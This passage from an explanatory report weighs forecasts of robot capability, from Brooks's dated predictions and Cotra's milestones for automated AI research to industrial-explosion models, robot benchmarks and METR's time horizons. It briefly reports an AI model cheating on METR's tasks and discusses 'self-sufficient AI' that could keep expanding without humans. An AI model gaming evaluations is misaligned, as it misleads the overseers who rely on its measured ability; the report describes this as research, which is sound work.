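Brooks has attached dates to his predictions, so events could refute them. He considers a demonstration solid if it "works again and again", and Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) likewise distinguishes striking videos from reliable, repeated work in the real world. Testing such predictions also requires deciding in advance whether remote help counts. Brooks does not regard Waymo's robotaxis as the fully driverless cars that companies once promised, because staff can intervene remotely, and he could make the same objection to robots.

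The dated tests below come from Brooks's forecasts. The undated ones follow from the sceptics' arguments, though no sceptic has committed to changing their view if robots pass them.

| Result | Deadline | Source of the sceptical claim |
|---|---|---|
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | Before 2028 | Brooks |
| A delivery robot carries parcels from a vehicle into houses and puts them down inside the front door | Before 2028 | Brooks |
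| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Before 2030 | Brooks |
| Customers can buy a robot that finds its way around almost any American home, including stairs and clutter | Before 2030 | Brooks |
| A company profitably deploys humanoids with at least minimal dexterity | Before September 2035 | Brooks |
| A robot trained only on ordinary video matches people at a wide range of manual tasks | None | Brooks |
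| One robot makes a bed, hammers a nail and catches an egg without breaking it, all from Holson's January 2026 list of harder challenges | None | Understanding AI |
| The same model of robot does hours-long jobs at many unfamiliar sites, safely among people and at a lower total cost than human workers | None | Understanding AI |

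## The view that AI research progress will decide the pace

Optimists and sceptics both base their forecasts on what human researchers have achieved so far. A third group thinks that record will soon be a poor guide. If AI systems come to do most research and engineering, they could write robots' software, design their hands and motors, and direct the factories that build them. The pace of robotics progress in the 2010s and 2020s would then matter little, because it reflects the work of a limited number of human researchers.

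Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes this argument in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI research to be the first field that AI systems automate, and defines three milestones by what would happen if all the people stopped work. At "adequacy", the AI systems could still make some progress. At "parity", losing the AI systems would harm research more than losing the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people. In 2026, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Those guesses put supremacy at about 2031.

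Cotra argues that at parity, millions of AI researchers would be at work instead of thousands of human ones. The systems they built would probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems, including the skills to operate robots, mines and chip factories. The main task would then be to build enough machines for those systems to control.

A robot that could learn a job from a few attempts would not need thousands of other robots to collect data first, which would remove the need for the deployment feedback loop that optimists rely on. But this step is also the most speculative, because it depends on an invention that nobody has made yet.

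### Brains, bodies and numbers

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about the physical side of this argument. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing in number if every human died. This is a much harder test than catching up, since robots could match skilled manual workers and still need people for a few unusual jobs.

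In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036 and might take only five years. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra suspects that humanoids are not very useful today mainly because their software is poor. Manufacturers already build thousands of them a year, so many robots would be available to run better software as soon as it arrived. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. He considers human hands far better than robot hands, and he stresses energy use, reliability and repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not economically viable, however good its software.

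Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry food at four miles an hour. Six years before the conversation, he saw them working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why but suspects maintenance and low profit margins.

They also disagree about how fast production could grow. Cotra asked whether production could be expected to double every year once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said that repairability is much harder to forecast. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. A factory system that makes 10,000 robots a year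 and doubles its output annually would take a similar time, about 13 years, to reach 100 million a year. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, although a shortage of reducers would currently limit it to about 500,000 a year.

Cotra suggested that AI might come close to self-sufficiency with only a few thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because a machine may do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there to do the rest. He agreed, though, that AI could direct human workers a decade or more before robots could cheaply replace them.

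Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the workers' knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on these jobs because it is profitable, and that sufficiently capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

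Teleoperation partly tests whether software or hardware is holding robots back. A remote operator supplies human intelligence, and companies could hire operators in countries where wages are low. If today's robots were cheap and durable enough for most manual work, large remote-controlled fleets should already be common, and they are not. This supports Lee on cost and durability. It is weaker evidence about dexterity, because an AI system might use the same hands more skilfully than an operator with clumsy controls and no sense of touch.

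### Robots that build robots

If AI can direct people before robots can replace them, factories could become much more productive while robots are still clumsy. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, make this the start of *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which describes three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
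2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Robots could catch up with software without this stage.

Growth is explosive in the second stage because factories can make their own robot workers, so each round of production increases the capacity for the next. Human workers can't be manufactured, so a country that doubled its number of factories today would not have enough people to staff the new ones.

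Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of this process from American government data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces every worker with robots and computer chips. He then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it produced. It would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods adapt to robots, which lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months.

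Today's economy could not start at that rate, because it has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production in the model still rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Robots are a small cost in these calculations. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. If it worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, recovering its price would take about five months. At a tenth of human speed, that would take 500 days, and the robot would have to last that long without much repair.

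The main weakness is that Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes researchers have already developed the AI and robot workers. He does give reasons to think that capable AI would lead to capable robots. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But his growth rates describe what would happen after robots had caught up, so they can't show when that will happen. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder similarly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

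Binder also argues that the growth would continue even if robots couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Lee's example of a mine in Chile is a problem for this argument, because the released workers would have to be in the right place with the right skills.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. So even if Cotra is right about AI research, the economic effects she expects depend on automating physical work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, reports no decisive evidence of a takeoff in growth at present.

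### What faster research can't shorten

AI systems that do research could readily speed up computer-based work. They could write control software, design neural networks, examine failed attempts and run simulations, and more of them could work in parallel if there were enough chips. Physical work is harder to speed up, but some of it can be divided among robots. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot needs 50 hours and ten robots need five.

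Wear testing is harder to speed up. Under normal load, a gearbox that has to last 5,000 hours must be tested for 5,000 hours, or about seven months without stopping. Running a hundred gearboxes for 50 hours each gives the same total but reveals little about how the parts behave near the end of their lives. Engineers can increase the load to wear parts out sooner, but they then have to check that ordinary use damages them in the same way. Such tests matter because some faults develop slowly, as when circuit boards in Agility's robots gradually bent.

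A finished design also needs moulds, production equipment and a factory. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years and specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive, according to Binder. He thinks robots working day and night might build a factory in three to six months, but the first generation of capable robots would have to come from factories built without their help.

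Suppose a new robot requires 12 months of research followed by 12 months of physical testing. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes 1.2 months, but the testing still takes 12. The whole project then takes 13.2 months instead of 24, which is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the research took no time at all, the project would still take 12 months, half the original time.

If physical testing takes a share *p* of a project's original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

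| Physical testing's share of original time | Speed-up if research is 10 times faster | Speed-up if research is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the project needs as much testing as before. If better simulations and choices of experiment halved the testing, the two-year project would take 7.2 months, making it 3.3 times faster. This is why Cotra's prediction about learning from less data matters more than the number of AI researchers. A new model for an existing robot doesn't require wear testing of new parts, so robot software could improve much faster than robot hands and joints.

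### Agents that train robots

Since early 2026, researchers have been giving coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, control of robotics experiments. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) describes one of the most ambitious attempts, at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. People first helped the agents write programs to reset each task and judge whether the robot had succeeded. The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, running the robot and studying the results.

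The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. On pin insertion, they reached 100% success sooner than a leading method that relies on human help. However, the robots had eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each attempt would have a 99% chance of succeeding within eight. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the robot sees each failure and must recover from it, which is a useful skill. In a factory, though, the lost time would also matter.

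Their results also show how physical work limits the agents. Three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with a real robot, where friction and movement were less predictable. Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each made the real task about two and a half times faster, cutting it from about five hours to two. Individual robots also stood idle for more of the time because the agents spent longer reading one another's work.

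*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such agents learn or merely try more often. The researchers, at the company Luma AI, tested seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. They compared one long session with three fresh attempts that took the same total time, and compared agents that could save programs and notes for later tasks with agents that could not. A separate program graded the results on starting positions the agents had never seen.

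The agents did learn, but a long session beat a short one only when the short one would have ended before the first success. Saved experience helped most when a model already succeeded some of the time. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% without saved experience, 42% with its own and 61% with programs and notes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents also passed on mistakes. One wrote a success detector that was wrong about 91% of the 699 attempts it marked as successful, and later sessions inherited it.

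The agents transferred only part of what they learned. Programs written by Opus 5 succeeded 88% of the time on tasks it had practised, 60% when the scene or hardware changed, 33% on new tasks in the same simulator, and 29% in a different simulator.

The physical trials gave each agent up to 12 hours to practise a task, such as standing a cup upright or stacking blocks. The best finished program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, scored 70% on scenes that a person had set up. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with a finished program but 88% when it chose each movement live, although a typical attempt then took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. Practice results overstated the agents' performance because the agents reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of them then succeeded on all ten new scenes. Practice also wore through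 the robot's gripper pads.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent train π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. The agent wrote programs to do each task, recorded their successful attempts and used the recordings as training data. In simulation, the trained model scored 94% on household tasks, almost matching the programs, but on the hardest set of tasks it scored 47% and the programs scored 68%. It beat the programs on only 15 of 305 tasks. The simulator for the hardest tasks was slower and produced about a seventh as many demonstrations per hour, so data was scarce even though the research was automated.

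The best support for the third position is that stronger general-purpose models also tended to control robots better. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were one point apart on a general index of AI ability but 15 percentage points apart on the hardest robot tasks. This suggests that progress made for software can carry over to robots without a robotics breakthrough, although each model used its own coding tool, which may explain part of the difference. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real-robot set-ups, and that notes from one model helped a weaker one.

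People still did important parts of the research. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent carried out most of 14 rounds of experiments on four-legged walking, but a person chose the broad direction. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), Yu built a system that trains and tests robot models without supervision. In the one series of models Yu measured, the system was no better than a person at choosing which version to keep.

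## What robots can do reliably today

All three positions assume something about what robots can do now, and company videos are poor evidence of it. A robot that folds a towel on camera may fail with a different towel or in different lighting. Rivière and Denain therefore chose 14 specific tasks for their February 2026 survey and gathered the best evidence they could find on each.

### Fourteen tasks

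Five of the tasks are industrial, six are household chores, and three mainly involve travel from one place to another. Rivière and Denain looked for tasks that matter economically, use widely needed skills, and have been attempted often enough to judge. For each task, they assessed the best autonomous robot of any shape on its success rate, speed, cost, and ability to handle new objects and places. They reviewed published evidence and interviewed roboticists, but ran no tests of their own.

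They then sorted the tasks into five categories:

1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the work in the real world, but only in a few places or under restrictions.
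5. Production deployment: robots do the work commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

| Task | Category | Success rate | Speed | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human or faster | Wide range of objects, in warehouses arranged for the robot |
| Inspect cables and seabeds underwater | Production | No published figure; probably well above 99% | About 1.5 knots | Works in open water |
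| Deliver food | Pilot | No figure; wheeled robots occasionally get stuck | 7 km/h on wheels, up to 15 km/h on four legs | Small zones in a few cities |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot | No figure | Up to about 4 km/h for similar robots | Mostly fixed, mapped buildings |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% in a one-hour demonstration | 4 times slower than a person | None |
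| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 99.4% on napkins, 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items | 60% of human speed on napkins; at least 10 times slower on jeans | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | No overall figure; first attempts often fail | Slow; some videos run at 10 times real speed | New homes and objects, according to the developer |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | No full attempt; 100% on four rigid connectors in easy reach | 27 seconds per connector | None |
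| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | 83% on threading shoelaces; low or unclear elsewhere | 3 to 5 times slower | None |
| Water plants | Significant limits | No figure; visible spills | Up to 2 times slower | None |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No full attempt | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some cleaning in new homes, according to the developer |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | No full attempt | About 10 times slower | Little; remote operators handled many unusual cases |
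| Cook simple meals | Early research | No full attempt | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | No full attempt | No figure | None |

The definitions are demanding. The furniture robot has to build a model it has never practised on, and take no more than four times as long as a person. The PC has to start up after the robot connects the cables. A low rating therefore doesn't rule out impressive performance on part of a task.

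For most of the tasks in the table, nobody has published a success rate for the whole job, so Rivière and Denain had to infer reliability from videos or from customers' continued use of the robots.

### Why robots deliver lunch but can't cook it

All three navigation tasks have reached at least pilot deployment, but only one of the eleven others has. Navigation tolerates small errors. A robot that crosses a room ten centimetres off its intended path still arrives, but a hand ten centimetres off misses the glass. A navigating robot also mostly avoids touching things, so it has few contact forces to control, and skills learned in simulation work better on the real machine.

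Warehouse picking is the exception among manipulation tasks, largely because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves goods such as books, bottles and bags of sweets between storage compartments. It works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers, works on its own only after an employee has driven it into position.

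Furniture assembly offers few such simplifications. The closest attempt Rivière and Denain found was at Berkeley, where a robot held planks in position for a simple shelf. The robot handled only one type of plank, the last plank had special handles, and a person drove in all the screws. A robot that did the whole assembly would also need to use tools, handle small and oddly shaped parts, and follow a plan with many steps.

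Cooking has the same difficulties and adds time pressure. Burning an onion, unlike dropping a shirt, can't be undone. Kitchens differ, and hot pans make some mistakes dangerous. As of February 2026, no robot other than specialised appliances had made pasta or a salad. Zippy, a pair of robot arms that helps professional chefs, cooks meat on a griddle at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and chop the ingredients first.

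Most robots that companies have deployed are purpose-built systems doing simple tasks. Robot foundation models dominate the harder tasks, where commercial use has barely begun. Deployed robots therefore provide little evidence for the optimists' theory of training.

### Changes since February

Laundry is the clearest case for a higher rating. Rivière and Denain found no company that used robots commercially on the full range of ordinary clothes. Two weeks later, Physical Intelligence published Weave's account of its robots folding T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers for customers in laundromats and homes. Weave uses remote helpers, but this still amounts to a pilot deployment.

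Robots have also made a little progress in cooking. The survey's definition requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no system had tried. In August, Skild's robot cooked pancakes after seeing one video, but Skild has not published how often it completes the whole task.

Robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Yet Wulfmeier, a researcher at the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Fortune (2026) that current training methods can reach about 80% success on a fairly wide range of tasks. Both figures can be right, because success rates depend on which tasks are tested and how much the robot has practiced each one. Wulfmeier thinks the remaining failures come from a very large number of rare situations, the same problem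 that delayed self-driving cars.

### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson, who now works at OpenAI, set his 15 challenges after watching robots kickbox at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. He thought people would rather see robots do chores. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he demonstrated all the tasks himself and promised medals to the first robots to do them.

To prevent the usual tricks, Holson required the robot to be a general-purpose machine working autonomously and the video to run at real speed without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as he did.

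Physical Intelligence claimed ten of the tasks. Three other groups reported one each: IHMC Robotics, Sunday Robotics and the Chinese company Star Motion Era.

| Event | Medal | Task | First group to report success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Bronze | Go through a push door with a round knob | IHMC Robotics |
| | Silver | Go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | None |
| | Gold | Go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle | Physical Intelligence |
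| Laundry | Bronze | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Turn a sock inside out | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Straighten a dress shirt's sleeve, hang it up and fasten a button | None |
| Tools | Bronze | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Pick the right key from a keyring and turn it in a lock | Physical Intelligence (easier version) |
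| Fingertips | Bronze | Roll up a pair of socks | Sunday Robotics |
| | Silver | Use a dog-waste bag | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Peel an orange without a tool | Star Motion Era |
| Wet work | Bronze | Wipe a worktop with a wet sponge | Physical Intelligence |
| | Silver | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Physical Intelligence |
| | Gold | Wash a greasy pan | Physical Intelligence |

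*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a recent version of its general model for each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. The robots completed the tasks 52% of the time and got through 72% of the work on average, which implies that failed attempts got a little over 40% of the way on average. Fine-tuning a model that had never trained on robot data produced no successes.

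Physical Intelligence's robot also peeled an orange, but it used a metal tool, which broke the rules. Some reports count this task anyway, which is why they credit the company with 11. The company made the key task easier by letting the robot pick the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted someone to drop a keyring into its hand. The company didn't attempt the dress shirt because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

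Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months. He explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* why cameras had worked so much better than he expected. A camera close to the fingers shows their rubber tips bending and the object deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can judge the pressure by watching the knife sink into the bread. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

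He still doubts that the skills would work with a different table, lighting or sock. He said each step towards more general ability seems to take about ten times as much data. If that is right, a sock skill that took eight hours of data would need 80 hours to become one step more general and 800 hours to become two steps more general.

The contest also shows which tasks have become possible, not how reliably robots can do them, because one success filmed without cuts earns a medal. A robot that ruined its work half the time could still win one, but a launderette could not use it.

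Star Motion Era has since claimed faster results, according to a summary of Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. The company says its robot used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence, and peeled an orange by hand in under two minutes. It also says the robot learned the sock task from 120 examples instead of 176. The summary gives no success rates.

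### The harder set

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson describes current robots as having the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer. Holson published 15 new tasks in January 2026, and several can't be done slowly, such as one that involves an egg in flight.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
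| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put a cover on a duvet |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand | Sort a hand of playing cards |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and fasten the seat belt |

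The ketchup task is a response to complaints from viewers that the first robots were waving sponges around without cleaning much. Holson relaxed one rule and now lets robotics companies speed up their videos, because he had found it impossible to stop them.

By early September 2026, more than seven months after Holson published the list, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks. Physical Intelligence had claimed to solve ten of the original tasks in half that time. This suggests that the new tasks are much harder, but it is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may have worked on other things. Some earlier results come close. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots had already made beds in unfamiliar homes, but Holson's task requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

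### Learning from one demonstration

The robots in both the survey and the Olympics mostly needed hours of data for every new task. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each claimed to have reduced that to one demonstration. Their models use in-context learning, which means they take the demonstration as an input without being retrained. People do something similar when they show a chatbot one example of the answer they want.

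Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, unzipping a pouch and taking money out of a wallet. A person demonstrated each task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which recorded 3 to 12 seconds of movement and video. The robot then succeeded 59% of the time on average. After brief extra training on five minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations, it succeeded 83% of the time.

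Some of its behaviour went beyond copying. Given separate demonstrations of opening a pouch and taking out money, the robot joined the two and worked out the movements in between. A version trained briefly on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush could also do it with a banana. However, Generalist says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those from extra training. It also chose the test tasks without regard to the original training data, so some may have been partly familiar.

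Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a robot that did four jobs, each after watching one video of a person doing it: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making coffee and assembling a kit. The jobs took up to ten minutes and were not in the training data. The robot began potting the plant five minutes after the person finished recording. When it had a cup of water instead of the watering can shown in the video, it used the cup.

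Skild's main result is a 66% success rate per step on unfamiliar tasks when the robot was shown a video, against 9% when it received written instructions instead. People stepped in after failures so that the robot could try the remaining steps. Mossalgue points out in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that outsiders cannot tell from this result how often the robot finishes a job alone. Ordinary training still gives better results with enough data. Skild estimates that one video is worth about 380 teleoperated demonstrations, but 2,000 demonstrations raised the success rate to 86%.

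No independent test of Generalist's GEN-1.5 or Skild AI's S1 has appeared. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* and TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video* both note that the figures come only from the developers. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* (2026) adds that outsiders can't try S1 and that Skild has not released a paper.

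Taken at face value, the results suggest that the cost of introducing a robot to a new task is falling quickly, which is one of the conditions for the optimists' forecasts to come true. The results don't show that the robot will then do the task dependably.

### How small failure rates add up

A robot's success rate on individual steps can be much higher than its success rate on a whole job. Suppose a job has *n* steps, the robot completes each with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the robot finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. The last column below represents an eight-hour shift at one step a minute.

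| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 480 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

METR usually uses a 50% success rate as its standard for software. To complete a 100-step job at that rate, a robot would need to succeed 99.3% of the time on each step. At 66% per step, it would complete even a ten-step job less than 2% of the time.

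Real robots don't fit the formula exactly, because they can often notice a mistake and try again. If a robot with 99% success per step could repair half of its failures, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. This makes recovery very valuable, and it is why jobs with irreversible mistakes, such as cooking, are so hard.

Failures also tend to cluster. A robot that works perfectly on 99 days out of 100 and fails at everything on the other day has a 99% success rate per step, but it also finishes 99% of its jobs, however many steps each one has. But a step that works well from a tidy starting position may fail when the previous step has left the shirt crooked, and testing each step separately doesn't reveal this.

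How much a robot's errors matter also depends on whether the work is many separate jobs or one long one. Rivière and Denain report that one of Dyna's robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. That means about five bad napkins, which is hardly a problem because each napkin is a separate job. If all 850 folds had been steps in a single job, the robot would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing it. Companies can therefore sell robots for short, repetitive work long before the same robots can do jobs with many dependent steps, such as cooking dinner.

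### How to read a demonstration

Brooks told Scientific American that when people see a robot do one difficult thing well, they mistakenly assume it can do related things, as they could reasonably assume about a person. A few questions help establish how much a video of a robot proves.

- Was a person controlling the robot, or rescuing it between steps? Tesla's drink-serving robots are the best-known example, but Rivière and Denain also judged that 1X's home robot was probably not autonomous when it watered plants. If a company doesn't use the word "autonomous", the safest assumption is that somebody was helping.
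- Does the video run at real speed? Falling water or a person walking past can give away a faster playback. Slowness may be acceptable in an empty house, but not beside a production line.
- How many attempts did the company make? A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one is enough for a video. Figure's uncut hour of package sorting is much better evidence than a short clip. Even ten successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate of about 75%.
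- Had the robot trained on that object, in that room? Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had learned those particular locks.
- What counted as success? Finishing a job, finishing most of its steps, and finishing it with help are different achievements, and companies report all three as percentages.

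Outside tests would settle many of these questions, but they are expensive because somebody has to provide the robots and reset the scene after every attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an essay in the newsletter It Can Think, describes RoboArena, a service that tries to share the cost. Developers submit their models, and volunteers compare them in pairs on real robots. The comparisons rank the models against each other, as chess ratings rank players, so they don't show whether any model is good enough to use.

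Some teams have cheated even under this system. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteered as judges and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Another opportunity for public testing comes in December 2026, when the American standards agency NIST and others plan to present a range of humanoid challenges at a conference in California, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

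## How fast robots improve compared with software

A forecast needs a rate of improvement as well as a starting point. For software, most people use METR's time horizon. Robotics has no equivalent, so forecasters have to borrow a rate from another field or estimate one from contests that are only a year or two old.

### How METR times software

METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, though it has to estimate some of the times. It gives each AI system the same tasks, with six attempts at each, and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

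On METR's original tasks, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. At that rate, a system with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

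The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI system works on it. METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. By the same rule, folding napkins for 24 hours shows only that a robot can do a very short task.

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

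| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The doubling time depends on the starting date. It was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends on the tasks. With the older task set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

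The best systems have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the test's tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Software is still far ahead of robots by any of these figures, but nobody can say exactly how fast it is improving in late 2026.

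### The same measure in other fields

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other kinds of work showed a similar trend. It used nine existing benchmarks with public scores, rather than new experiments, and estimated how long each task would take a person.

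When a benchmark reported separate results for easy and hard tasks, they could fit a curve as before. When it gave only an overall score, they assumed the curve had the same slope as in METR's software tests and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This method can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
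|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months, or 0.6 doublings a year |

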